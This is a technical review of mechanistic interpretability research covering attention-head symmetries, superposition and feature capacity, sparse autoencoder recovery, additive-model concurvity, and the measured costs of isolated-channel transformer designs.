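Attention heads resemble the second row. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) contrasts ordinary neurons, which can only be rescaled individually, with heads, whose outputs can undergo any invertible linear map. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) explains why. One matrix selects the content that a head copies, another writes it back to the residual stream, and only their product affects the result. For two heads with four coordinates each, *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) counts 40,320 ways to reorder the eight coordinates. Of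 these, 1,152 keep each head's coordinates together, and the rest mix coordinates between heads and generally change the output.

Even the division into heads is not always unique. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) notes that two heads with the same attention pattern can together produce one head's output, for example 30% from one and 70% from the other. A network with a spare head can therefore store the same content twice, much as an additive decoder with a spare block can draw one ball as two faint copies.

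### Symmetry and meaning

A symmetry of the weights shows which networks compute the same function, but it does not determine what any unit responds to. Although a ReLU fixes the axes up to order and scale, a neuron on one of those axes can still respond to both red patches and dog snouts, and reordering or rescaling the neurons will not separate the two.

Conversely, a feature can be meaningful without having its own coordinate. In many language models, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, if one model has a given linear property of this kind, so does every model that makes the same predictions. A linear map keeps parallel lines parallel, but it can spread a feature that occupied only channel 1 over both channels.

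Symmetries are also a useful check on measurements. An attention head computes its attention weights by comparing "queries" with "keys". Doubling its query weights and halving its key weights leaves its behavior unchanged. But *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that such rescaling changes the size of the gradients, so it can change which heads rank highest by gradient size. A ranking that changes this way partly reflects an arbitrary choice of scale.

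### What remains of a head after the sum

A standard transformer layer adds its heads' contributions together before any later layer receives them. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) states a theorem that no linear map can recover one head's contribution from this sum alone.

The theorem is too strong as worded. Suppose head 1 produces the number a and writes it along (1, 0), while head 2 produces b and writes it along (1, 1). The sum is (a + b, b). Its second coordinate is b, and subtracting that from the first gives a, so a linear map recovers both contributions exactly. Cirrincione acknowledges this possibility in a remark on the definition. When the number of heads times the width of each head equals the width of the model, the joint map from head outputs to their sum is generically invertible. BERT-Base, an older language model, meets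 this condition with 12 heads of width 64 and a model width of 768. The printed proof also relies on two different outputs of a head producing the same contribution, but it assumes that the head's output matrix has full rank, which makes this impossible.

Without the output weights, though, the sum doesn't show which part came from which head. If a = 3 and b = 2, the sum is (5, 2). Two heads that write along (1, 0) and (0, 1) would produce the same sum from the numbers 5 and 2. A researcher can tell these cases apart only with access to the weights.

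Cirrincione calculates that recovering one head in BERT-Base leaves 360,448 numbers ambiguous per layer for a sequence of 512 tokens. This is the total size of the other 11 heads' outputs (512 × 11 × 64). The sum leaves none of those outputs ambiguous, because the joint map is invertible.

Information is actually lost when heads write along overlapping directions. If two heads both write along (1, 0), a sum of 5 could come from 3 and 2 or from 1 and 4, and even someone who knows the weights cannot tell which. The residual stream causes a similar problem because the next part of the layer, a small feedforward network, receives the heads' sum added to the stream's earlier contents. In BERT-Base, this combines two vectors of 768 numbers into one, so a linear map generally cannot separate them. Cirrincione leaves open whether a nonlinear map could do better.

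Cirrincione applied random invertible maps inside the heads of a layer with random weights, and the output changed only by rounding error. This numerical test confirms the symmetry within heads but does not address recovery. Kerce and Fox's isolated design keeps the heads' contributions separate by giving each head its own coordinates.

### Recovering the modules of a modular teacher

Modules can also be sets of weights that a network combines to suit each task. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally*, study when one network can recover the modules of another. The "teacher" has M modules, Θ⁽¹⁾ to Θ⁽ᴹ⁾. Each task has a hidden code z, and the teacher's first-layer weights for that task are

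W(z) = Σ_m z⁽ᵐ⁾Θ⁽ᵐ⁾.

The "student" has the same architecture but sees only the teacher's inputs and outputs, so it has to infer its own code for each task. If it matches the teacher perfectly, its modules are linear combinations of the teacher's, apart from the order and signs of the hidden units. The theorem has three main conditions:

- Every module appears in at least one training task.
- The training tasks are connected, so that no group of modules appears only in isolation from the rest.
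- The student has exactly as many modules and hidden units as the teacher.

It also requires inputs that cover the whole input space, along with some technical conditions.

Connection matters because the student adds modules together one hidden unit at a time. Suppose there are six modules, and the training tasks combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. These tasks cover every module, but the student may have arranged the hidden units in one order for modules 1 to 3 and in another for modules 4 to 6. A new task that combines 1 with 6 would then add weights from mismatched hidden units. Training tasks that combine 3 with 4 force a consistent order. The student can then solve every combination, and the number of training tasks it needs grows only linearly with the number of modules.

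A student with more modules than training tasks could use a separate module for each task, without finding the parts that tasks share. Schug and colleagues found that a little extra capacity helped training. With discrete tasks, recovery became noticeably worse when the student had more than eight times the teacher's hidden units or more than twice its modules. With continuous tasks, extra capacity did little harm.

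The theorem still doesn't guarantee that each student module matches one teacher module. If the teacher has one module for pushing and another for jumping, the student could have one that adds the two and one that subtracts them, with task codes that compensate. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find a perfect student. Schug and colleagues note that modular networks often collapse into solutions that don't use their modules.

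In their experiments, the modular networks solved unseen combinations much better than two non-modular designs when the training tasks included every module. The modular networks did worse when the training tasks left one module out. However, *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) finds that standard networks also learn to handle new combinations as data and model size grow, provided the training tasks cover the range of possible tasks well enough. When these networks succeed, a linear readout can recover the parts of a task from their hidden activations, even though the designer set aside no modules for those parts.

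*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) extends the question to language models. It gives sufficient conditions for recovering, up to relabeling, reusable skills and the routes by which information passes between them. The skills are modules in a hierarchy assumed to underlie the training text, so the theorem does not assign them to particular heads or channels.

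## Does isolation only move superposition inside each channel?

Isolated wiring can keep one channel's content out of another, but it does not limit how many features a channel stores. That leads to an objection:

1. There are more useful features than dimensions.
2. Most features are rarely active, so overlap between their directions costs little.
3. Training rewards a network for storing them all.
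4. Isolation limits the traffic between channels, not the packing of features within one.

If all four premises are true, isolation replaces one large superposed space with several smaller ones, and a researcher who examines a channel must still separate superposed features, though on a smaller scale. The mathematics supports this conclusion for the average amount of overlap, but the harm that overlap does depends on which features share a channel.

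### Packing features into too few dimensions

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition with a small network that compresses n feature values into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i. Entry (i, j) of WᵀW is the dot product of the directions for features i and j, and it determines how much of feature j leaks into the reading of feature i. In the training data, each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared error, with more weight on important features.

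In the simplest case, a network stores two features in one dimension, with W = (1, −1), so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, with value 0.8, then WᵀWx is (0.8, −0.8). The ReLU sets −0.8 to 0, which gives the correct values, 0.8 and 0. If both features have the value 0.8, they cancel, and the network outputs 0 for both.

Shi and colleagues calculated how well this works for two independent features that are either 0 or 1, each active with probability p. The ReLU decoder explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 95% when p is 0.05. The best linear decoder explains only 50%, however rare the features are. So a feature can be present even when a linear probe for it scores poorly.

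This arrangement requires the ReLU. A network without one stores only the m most important features, each along its own perpendicular direction. Adding the ReLU doesn't change this when features are active most of the time, but it lets the network store more features as they become rarer. When features far outnumber dimensions, the number stored per dimension depends on how rare the features are, not on the number of dimensions, so doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features stored. This supports the objection because it suggests that a narrower channel would hold fewer features but pack them just as densely.

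### Dividing up the dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure the share of a dimension that each feature gets. They define the *capacity* of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1. Two features that point in opposite directions have capacity ½ each, and five arranged as a pentagon have 2/5 each. The capacities of all the features can never add up to more than the number of dimensions.

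The researchers also worked out every arrangement that reaches this limit. Each one divides the features into blocks that occupy perpendicular subspaces, although there may be only one block. Features interfere only with others in the same block, and the capacities of the features in a block add up to the block's number of dimensions. The subspaces don't have to line up with the network's coordinates.

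Isolated channels fit this pattern, so isolation doesn't have to waste any capacity. The designer just sets the size and position of the blocks, which training would otherwise have chosen. Elhage and colleagues' network often formed many small blocks, such as a triangle of features in one plane and two features pointing in opposite directions along a separate line. Scherlis and colleagues' network, which computes a sum of squares, formed one large block.

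Small blocks do make a network somewhat easier to interpret. With suitable axes, each coordinate in a small block mixes only the few features in that block, whereas a coordinate in a large block may mix a little of every feature in it.

### 4,096 features in 512 dimensions

Suppose a network stores 4,096 features as directions of length 1 in a space of 512 dimensions. They can't all be perpendicular, and a short calculation gives the least possible overlap. For d directions in m dimensions, the diagonal entries of WᵀW add up to d, and the matrix has at most m nonzero eigenvalues. The squares of all its entries must then add up to at least d²/m. Subtracting the diagonal leaves at least d²/m − d for the overlaps between different features, or

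d/m − 1

per feature on average. This is 4,096/512 − 1 = 7.

Dividing the space into 16 channels of 32 dimensions, each with 256 of the features, gives the same minimum, 256/32 − 1 = 7.

| | One space of 512 dimensions | 16 channels of 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Features that share a space | 4,096 | 256 |
| Minimum total squared overlap per feature | 7 | 7 |
| Other features it is spread over | 4,095 | 255 |
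| Typical overlap with each of them | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Overlap with features in other channels | Not applicable | 0 |
| Capacity per feature | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The typical overlap is the square root of the average squared overlap, √(7/4,095) or √(7/255). The largest overlap in each space can't be smaller than this, by the Welch bound, a classical result about packing directions. The comparison doesn't depend on a perfect arrangement, since the average total is about 8 in both designs when the directions are random.

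Isolation thus leaves the total unchanged and concentrates it on fewer features. To see what this does to a reading, suppose that 16 other features are active, each with value 1, and that the overlaps have random signs. In the undivided space, the typical error is √(16 × 7/4,095), or about 0.17. With channels, the result depends on where the 16 features are:

- If they are a random selection from all the features, the typical error is still about 0.17. But in about 36% of cases none of them is in the channel being read, and there is no error at all.
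- If they are all in other channels, there is never any error.
- If they are all in the same channel, the typical error is about 0.66, four times as large as without isolation.

The objection is therefore right that isolation does not reduce average squared error when activity is random, but it does not account for how much the grouping of features matters when activity is not random.

### Are there more features than dimensions?

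The best-known evidence for large numbers of features comes from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each internal vector of the original network as a sum of a few of them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of these on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial language model from Anthropic, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on any one token, and many entries responded to a recognizable subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. This supports the premises that features are numerous and that each is rarely active.

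However, the researchers chose the dictionary sizes, so these numbers are not counts of the model's features. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The remaining entries, about 12 million, still far outnumber the few thousand dimensions of a typical residual stream, but an autoencoder can split one feature into several entries. Shi and colleagues also cite evidence that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well on several common tests. Counting entries could also underestimate the number of features, since Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their set is incomplete, and their reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

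Language models therefore probably have more useful features than dimensions, but nobody yet knows whether a real channel holds 2 features per dimension or 200. Not every network has more useful features than dimensions. The two-ball images, for example, have only four factors.

### Features that never occur together

How rarely features are active does affect whether they share dimensions. In Scherlis and colleagues' network, sharing depends on the features' kurtosis k, which measures how much of their variation comes from occasional large values. If k is 3 or less, each feature gets either a whole dimension or none. For a feature that is active with probability p and takes a random value from a range centered on zero when active, k = 9/(5p), so sharing is worthwhile only when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.05, k is 36, and features share dimensions if their importance is between about 6% and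 100% of the level at which they would get a whole dimension.

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that *mutual exclusiveness* may be more fundamental than rarity. The previous word can't be both "the" and "Alice", so a network can store all the possible previous words along overlapping directions without two ever being active together. The subject of the sentence can be active at the same time as the previous word, so its possible values should go in a perpendicular subspace.

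They tested this in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, using 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, and at most one feature in each group was active at a time. After training, features in the same group overlapped, while features in different groups were perpendicular. The network left only 5.9% of the variance unexplained. The network's wiring did not separate the groups, so the pattern of feature activity was enough to produce two separate subspaces.

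The researchers then looked for such subspaces in GPT-2 Small. Their method rotates the model's internal vectors and divides the rotated coordinates into groups, so that each vector has a close neighbor within every group. To test the subspaces, they changed one piece of information in the input, such as the previous word, and measured how concentrated its effect was in a single subspace. On a scale where 0 means an even spread, their subspaces scored 0.71 on average. Groups of the same sizes made from the model's original coordinates scored 0.21, and the best of five alternatives scored 0.56.

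This gives some support to the idea that a channel could hold the possible values of one variable. If only one of its 256 features is active at a time, the 0.17 overlaps don't disturb the reading of that feature. They produce only weak false readings of the inactive features, which a small negative bias can remove. But Huang and Hahn found their subspaces in an ordinary network, and they had to learn the sizes from the data by merging subspaces that shared too much information. A designer who fixes 16 equal channels in advance has to guess the sizes, and the wiring does not determine which group of features training puts in which channel.

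### The features a designer would like to put together

Designers may want a channel to cover one topic, such as animals, but the features of a topic tend to occur together. Elhage and colleagues imagine an image classifier with one bundle of features for animals (fur, ears and eyes) and another for buildings (corners, windows and doors). When an animal is in view, most of the animal features are active at once, and isolation makes interference worse in that case.

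Training tends to avoid this. One experiment used two sets of ten features and a network with ten dimensions. The features within a set were always active together. The network learned perpendicular directions for the ten features in each set, so only features from different sets overlapped. If those ten dimensions were separate channels of width one, the arrangement with the least interference would give each channel one feature from each set, such as fur and windows. The two features would seldom interfere because the sets are seldom active together, but no single concept would describe the channel.

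If two features that occur together, a and b, have to share a crowded space, the network first places their directions side by side. If there is still too little room, it stores only their combination, (a + b)/√2, and loses the difference between them. A channel for animals could therefore end up with a single "fur and ears" direction.

An arrangement that keeps interference low can thus be bad for interpretability if the alternatives in a channel have nothing in common except that they don't occur together. The two goals are compatible when people regard the alternatives as values of one thing, like the previous word.

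### What training keeps and what it drops

Training does not always reward a network for storing every feature. In Scherlis and colleagues' analysis, the network gives dimensions only to features that reduce the error enough. The most important features each get their own dimension, moderately important features share dimensions if they are rare enough, and the network ignores the rest.

Training settings also affect superposition. In a toy model with 1,000 features, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that weight decay, a standard setting that pulls weights towards or away from zero, reliably changes the degree of superposition. Most features are either almost fully represented or almost absent, and the more frequent ones are better represented. Elhage and colleagues reduced superposition by training a network on inputs altered to mislead it, but eliminating superposition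 took alterations 80% as large as the inputs.

The choice of error measure can matter as much. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Trained on squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the others. When the researchers switched to the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the network spread the errors evenly. Each feature then used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

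So a network with isolated channels can avoid heavy superposition, but this would be due to its training. A channel may also show little superposition because training has dropped features that would have shared it, which could reduce the network's accuracy.

### Does isolation really leave packing alone?

The remaining premise is that isolation does not limit packing. It holds because each block of a block-diagonal weight matrix is an ordinary dense matrix and can therefore store features along overlapping directions.

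The example with 4,096 features slightly favors isolation because it puts each feature in exactly one channel. Channels that receive the same input can also share or duplicate a feature, as when the spare block drew a faint second copy of a ball. Such a feature overlaps with others in both channels.

The example also divides the features evenly. Suppose 512 features have to fit into two channels of 32 dimensions. With 256 in each, the minimum squared overlap per feature is 7. If one channel holds 32 features and the other 480, the features in the first need not overlap at all, but those in the second have a minimum of 480/32 − 1 = 14. The average over all 512 rises to about 13. In an undivided space, the larger group could take up more dimensions. Uneven demand therefore makes superposition worse than it would be without isolation, unless training can move features to the less crowded channel,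 which it can't do if that channel lacks the necessary input.

### Channels of width one

A channel with only one coordinate can carry more than one feature. With 512 such channels and 8 features in each, the minimum total overlap is still 8/1 − 1 = 7, and each feature now overlaps completely with the other seven in its channel.

The sign of a single coordinate can distinguish two features that are never negative, as in the example with W = (1, −1). A third feature would have to share a sign with one of them, and a decoder could tell those two apart only if their typical sizes differed. A narrow channel can therefore usefully hold far fewer features than a wide one, but it can still hold more than one. Elhage and colleagues found that a network with one dimension and two features may keep only one of them or store both in opposite directions, depending on how rare and how important they are.

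Shi and colleagues mention another outcome, which Tom McGrath calculated for a version of this network without a bias. If both features are common and important, the network may store them in the same direction with equal weights, so its one number gives only their sum. A channel of width one has a single axis that can't be rotated, but it can still respond to two unrelated things.

### More channels than features

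If there are more channels than features, every feature can have its own channel. This removes the pressure that causes superposition, but features may still end up sharing a channel by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many neurons as features. The random initial weights can connect several features most strongly to the same neuron. Noise, or a penalty that favors sparse activity, can then preserve this arrangement while other neurons stay idle.

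The experiments did not use isolated channels, but isolation would not prevent the same accident. Spare width allows each channel to carry a single feature but does not guarantee it.

### Why the block theorems stop applying

Superposition violates the additive-decoder theorem's requirement of one latent variable per factor, which the proof depends on. If three factors vary freely, their values fill a three-dimensional region, and any continuous map from that region to a plane sends some different combinations of values to the same point.

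Superposition works only because features are rarely active, which leaves most of the region empty. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features stored in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature has the value 1 and the others are 0, projecting onto the three directions gives (1, −½, −½), and a ReLU turns this into the correct values, (1, 0, 0). As long as only one feature is active at a time, the possible points form three line segments that meet at zero. But if all three features are equally active, their directions sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from an input with no active features.

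Three line segments also violate the theorem's assumption that the factors vary over a region. The proof compares the effects of small changes in two factors at once, and such changes never occur in these data.

Klindt and colleagues point out that the theorems about classifiers also assume as many dimensions as factors, but real networks probably have far fewer dimensions than factors. Even if a theorem guaranteed that the 32 numbers in a channel could be recovered up to an invertible remapping, the channel's 256 features would still be mixed together. Separating them requires a further step that relies on sparsity.

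### Reading features when their directions are known

Suppose first that a researcher knows the direction of every feature and wants to work out which are active. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that recovers sparse signals from few measurements, shows when this is possible. Klindt and colleagues give the condition that a space of M dimensions needs to satisfy

M > K log(N/K),

up to a constant factor, where N is the number of features and K is the largest number active at once. The directions also have to be well arranged, as random ones usually are.

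If we use natural logarithms and ignore the constant, 512 dimensions can handle up to 156 active features out of 4,096, in any combination. A channel of 32 dimensions can handle up to 9 out of 256. The 16 channels together could handle 144, almost as many as the undivided space, but only if no channel has more than 9 active features. Including the constant would change these numbers, but the comparison would stay much the same.

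A single linear readout is simpler but needs more width, and the width it needs grows almost with the square of the number of active features. Isolation can therefore help such a readout if features that occur together are in different channels. If each feature is read by projecting onto its own direction, the error is at most the number of active features times the largest overlap between directions. Assuming every overlap is as small as the Welch bound permits, keeping this limit below 0.5 allows at most 12 active features in the undivided space. Each channel allows only 3, but the channels together allow 48 if activity is evenly spread.

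### Learning the directions from data

In a trained network, the directions are usually unknown. Researchers try to learn them with sparse dictionary learning, which includes sparse autoencoders. This method finds a dictionary that reconstructs each internal vector from a few entries. The units that indicate which entries are active are called latents.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) analyses when the method recovers the true features. It assumes that the features are independent, never negative and almost always zero, and that their directions overlap only slightly. If there are at least as many latents as features, a dictionary of the true directions reconstructs the data almost perfectly, but other dictionaries may do equally well.

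For example, suppose two features, a and b, are stored along perpendicular directions, and the latents are 2a + b and a + 2b. A decoder can recover a by doubling the first latent, subtracting the second and dividing by three, and it can recover b by swapping the latents. Both latents are positive whenever either feature is active, so a ReLU changes nothing. The reconstruction is perfect even though each latent responds to both features. Allowing only one active latent at a time would exclude this solution, which is why these methods need a sparsity constraint as well as a good reconstruction.

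Some bad solutions remain under the constraint. Suppose that only one latent may be active, and that during training the first latent comes to respond equally to a and b while the second never responds. The decoder then minimizes its error by outputting half of each feature. Neither a small change to the encoder alone nor a change to the decoder alone reduces the error, so training can get stuck. Tang and colleagues prove that such traps exist for a wide range of feature groupings. Resetting inactive latents during training can help, and it lowered the final error in their experiment on Llama 3.1 8B.

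Concepts that contain other concepts cause *feature absorption*. A latent may seem to stand for dogs but not activate on border collies, because another latent activates on that breed instead. Anyone who labeled the first latent "dog" after looking at a few examples would miss this exception.

The researchers measured these failures on artificial data with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, each active 1% of the time. Of the autoencoders they tested, each with 16,000 latents, one that keeps only the most active latents recovered 84.9% of the features, while a standard ReLU autoencoder recovered none. The ReLU autoencoder had about 2,800 latents active on a typical input, although only about ten true features were active, so its failure may be due more to a weak sparsity penalty than to a general problem with ReLU autoencoders. Tying some dictionary entries to known features raised the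 84.9% to 87.6%, but this requires information from outside the network.

Klindt and colleagues also note that a standard sparse autoencoder computes its latents with only one linear layer and one simple nonlinearity. This encoder is provably too simple to achieve the best recovery that compressed sensing allows, and more complex encoders recover more.

Isolation reduces the number of features in each dictionary from 4,096 to 256, but the overlaps are larger. Tang and colleagues' limit on the error of the true dictionary grows with the square of the largest overlap, so going from 0.04 to 0.17 raises it about sixteenfold. If the features in a channel are mutually exclusive, finding them is much easier, because every internal vector in that channel points along a single feature's direction and the directions are visible in the data. If the features occur together, a dictionary has to separate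 sums of strongly overlapping directions. The benchmark had only 1.3 features per dimension, compared with 8 in the example, so a recovery rate of 85% may be too optimistic for such a channel.

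## Transformers with isolated channels: what was built and measured

A module can use only the information that reaches it. The wiring guarantees this for any weights, however densely features are packed inside the module. How much this guarantee reveals depends on the module's input, which could be a labeled column of a table or some of the numbers that together represent a word.

### One named input per module

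Neural additive models are the most favorable case. They add up the outputs of subnetworks that each read one column of a table, so a plot of a subnetwork's output against its input shows everything the subnetwork does. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neural Additive Models* that these plots exactly describe how the model computes its prediction. The loss in accuracy varies. On intensive-care records, the additive models predicted deaths about as well as an ordinary neural network (scores of 0.830 and 0.832). On California house prices, their error was 0.562, compared with 0.492 for the ordinary network and 0.728 for linear regression. Agarwal and colleagues note that additive models are interpretable only if their inputs are interpretable.

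Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose every house in a table has twice as many rooms as bedrooms, and prices rise by $10,000 per room. A model that predicts prices in thousands of dollars could learn 10 × rooms, or 20 × bedrooms, or 30 × rooms − 40 × bedrooms. All three predict the same prices, but in the last one, bedrooms appear to make a house cheaper.

*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes the general problem, known as *concurvity*. If some function of one input is nearly equal to a sum of functions of the others, the model can add any multiple of it to one subnetwork and subtract the same multiple from the rest. In one of the paper's simulations, the outcome depended directly on x₅, which was roughly the square of another input, x₃. A model given x₅ had an error of 0.528, and a model given x₃ instead had an error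 of 0.539, so accuracy barely showed which input was the direct cause.

In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) trained additive models on data where the target was x₁ and x₂ was an exact copy of x₁. The models used both inputs. A penalty on correlation between the subnetworks' outputs made each model rely on one input, but which one was arbitrary. When the correlation between the inputs was 0.9 instead of perfect, the penalized models relied on x₁ more often.

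The problem is not always severe. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) compares several very different ways of fitting an additive model and finds that they produce nearly the same curves where data are plentiful. But in its housing data, average rooms and average bedrooms are correlated above 0.8, and the data determine the sum of their curves much better than either curve alone.

In all these cases, the bedroom subnetwork still receives only the number of bedrooms, so the wiring guarantee holds, but the subnetwork's curve doesn't show what a bedroom is worth. The problem is harder in language models because no channel has its own input. Every channel starts with part of the same word's *embedding*, the learned list of numbers that represents the word.

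### Two streams

Kerce and Fox's Dual-Stream Transformer splits its residual stream into a token stream and a context stream. The token stream starts with the word embeddings, and only attention adds to it. The context stream starts at zero, and only the feedforward networks add to it.

The dual-stream model restricts attention heads to copying content from the token stream, so they can't copy feedforward outputs. Keeping two totals is not a restriction by itself, because the residual stream of an ordinary transformer is also a sum of embeddings, attention outputs and feedforward outputs, which a researcher could add up separately.

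A stricter version freezes the token stream, which then contains the original embeddings at every layer, and attention writes to the context stream. This guarantees that whatever a head copies comes directly from the embeddings of words in the text. A researcher who sees which words a head attends to therefore also knows where its content came from.

### Four kinds of mixing

The designer also chooses how much the channels mix when heads copy content and write it back, and when the feedforward networks transform it. For six channels of 86 coordinates each, the options for a square weight matrix are:

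| Mixing | What the matrix can do | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Pass every channel through unchanged | 0 |
| Independent | Apply any linear map within each channel | 44,376 |
| Kronecker | Add multiples of whole channels to one another | 36 |
| Dense | Mix all coordinates freely | 266,256 |

For example, if one channel holds (1, 2) and another holds (3, 4), Kronecker mixing can add half of the second to the first, giving (2.5, 4). The method uses one weight for each pair of channels, so a researcher can read the whole matrix as a table of connections.

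An independent matrix can swap two coordinates in one channel and leave the other channels alone, but a Kronecker matrix cannot. This contradicts Kerce and Fox's description of the four options as a hierarchy in which each can express everything the previous ones can. Kronecker mixing lets information pass between channels but restricts what happens inside them, so it is not a looser form of isolation.

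Normalization can also let one channel affect another. Transformers rescale their internal vectors before each step, and standard normalization does this by subtracting the mean of all coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose two channels each hold (1, −1). The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so normalization leaves both channels unchanged. If the second channel becomes (7, −7), the standard deviation rises to 5 and the first channel shrinks to (0.2, −0.2). Kerce and Fox prevent this by normalizing each channel separately.

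### Routes that remain open

Information can still pass between channels by other routes. The dense queries and keys, which determine where each head attends, draw on both streams. If channel 1 records that the subject of a sentence is plural, head 2 can use this to attend to a plural noun instead of a singular one. The content it copies into channel 2 then indicates that the subject is plural.

The feedforward networks read both streams. In most of the models they are dense, so they can combine all the channels and write the result anywhere in the context stream. The last layer also reads every channel to predict the next token. Because each channel receives part of every word's embedding, several channels can store the same property from the start.

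Independent feedforward networks close only one of these routes. Even the most isolated model therefore guarantees less than an additive model, because a channel's contents can depend on all the preceding text.

### The cost in accuracy

Kerce and Fox trained small six-layer models on grade-school teaching materials. The last column of the table converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave the correct next token, assuming the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual.

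| Attention mixing | Feedforward mixing | Validation loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | 8.9% |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 8.4% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 8.2% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 7.3% |

Full isolation raised the loss by 8%, which means the typical probability given to the correct token fell by about 18%. Some of the increase may be due to model size, because independent matrices have far fewer weights than dense ones. In another comparison, which used Kronecker attention throughout, separating the streams also raised the loss, from 2.58 with one stream to 2.67 with two and 2.66 with a frozen token stream.

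These differences are small compared with an unexplained gap in the results. The six-head Kronecker model has a loss of 2.48 in the table above but 2.84 in the experiment on the number of heads, apparently with the same vocabulary and training length. Each loss is also a single value, with no measure of variation between training runs.

### What the specialization score measures

As the number of heads rose from 4 to 16, a specialization score rose from 0.42 to 0.85 and the loss fell slightly, from 2.86 to 2.80. Kerce and Fox conclude that interpretability and capacity can improve together.

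The score is 1 minus the mean cosine similarity across all pairs of heads, where each head is represented by its attention pattern averaged over many texts. For example, if one head divides its attention equally between the first and second words and another between the second and third, their patterns are (½, ½, 0) and (0, ½, ½). The cosine similarity is ½, so the score is ½.

The score measures differences in where heads attend. A head that always attends to the previous word and one that always attends to the first word can score close to 1, although neither tracks meaning. The score can also miss real specialization. One head might find the nouns that pronouns refer to while another finds verbs, but these words occur in different places in each text, so the two heads' averages could look much alike.

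Attention also became more focused as the number of heads grew, and narrow patterns overlap less regardless of what they pick out. Every model in this experiment used Kronecker mixing, so with no dense models for comparison, the rise could be due to having more heads rather than to restricting communication between them.

### Removing a stream

Kerce and Fox also removed one stream at a time from a trained model. The loss rose from 2.85 to 3.89 without the token stream and to 3.12 without the context stream. Replacing the token stream with embeddings of random words raised the loss to 3.65. By these numbers, random embeddings did less damage than zeros, though Kerce and Fox write the opposite.

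The experiment shows that the model uses both streams and that neither fully duplicates the other, but it gives little information about what they contain. Removing the token stream would probably do severe damage almost however the two streams divided the work, because that stream holds the words themselves and everything attention has copied.

In another test, they multiplied the attention scores by 16, which makes each head attend almost entirely to one word. The loss rose by 16% with Kronecker attention, 20% with dense attention and 27% with independent attention. None of the models collapsed, which they take as evidence that the models learned discrete procedures. If so, isolation was not the cause, since the dense model also kept working and the loss rose most with independent attention.

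### Late Fusion: four models compared

In *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, Kerce and Fox (2026) compared four models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Three had a frozen token stream. The one they recommend, the Late Fusion Architecture, combines independent attention with dense feedforward networks.

| Model | Attention / feedforward | Parameters | Validation loss | Stability | Ablation effect (d) |
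|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one stream | Dense / dense | 22.2M | 1.81 | 19% | −0.298 |
| Frozen stream only | Dense / dense | 21.2M | 1.84 | – | – |
| Late Fusion | Independent / dense | 18.5M | 1.91 | 42% | −0.158 |
| Most isolated | Independent / independent | 13.4M | 2.10 | 11% | −0.672 |

The main task was coreference, working out which earlier word a pronoun refers to. For each head, the researchers counted in how many of 29 cases the pronoun's strongest attention went to the correct word. The best Late Fusion head succeeded in 48.3% of cases and the best standard head in 46.9%, a difference of less than half a case. Each head was chosen from 36 because it scored highest on these same cases, so both figures are probably too high.

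Late Fusion did have more good heads, with 12 above 30% compared with 7 in the standard model, and the best ones were in neighboring layers, which would make them easier to find. The paper also compares Late Fusion's best heads with the same-numbered heads in the standard model, with differences as large as 48.3% against 6.9%. This comparison is uninformative because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily.

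The two papers describe the baseline differently. The Dual-Stream paper reports 48.3% for the same Late Fusion head but 25–30% for the heads of its dense baseline. The dense baseline in that paper's main comparison of mixing methods still had separate streams, so the lower figures may come from a model like the one in the second row of the table. The large gap disappears when the comparison is with a standard transformer.

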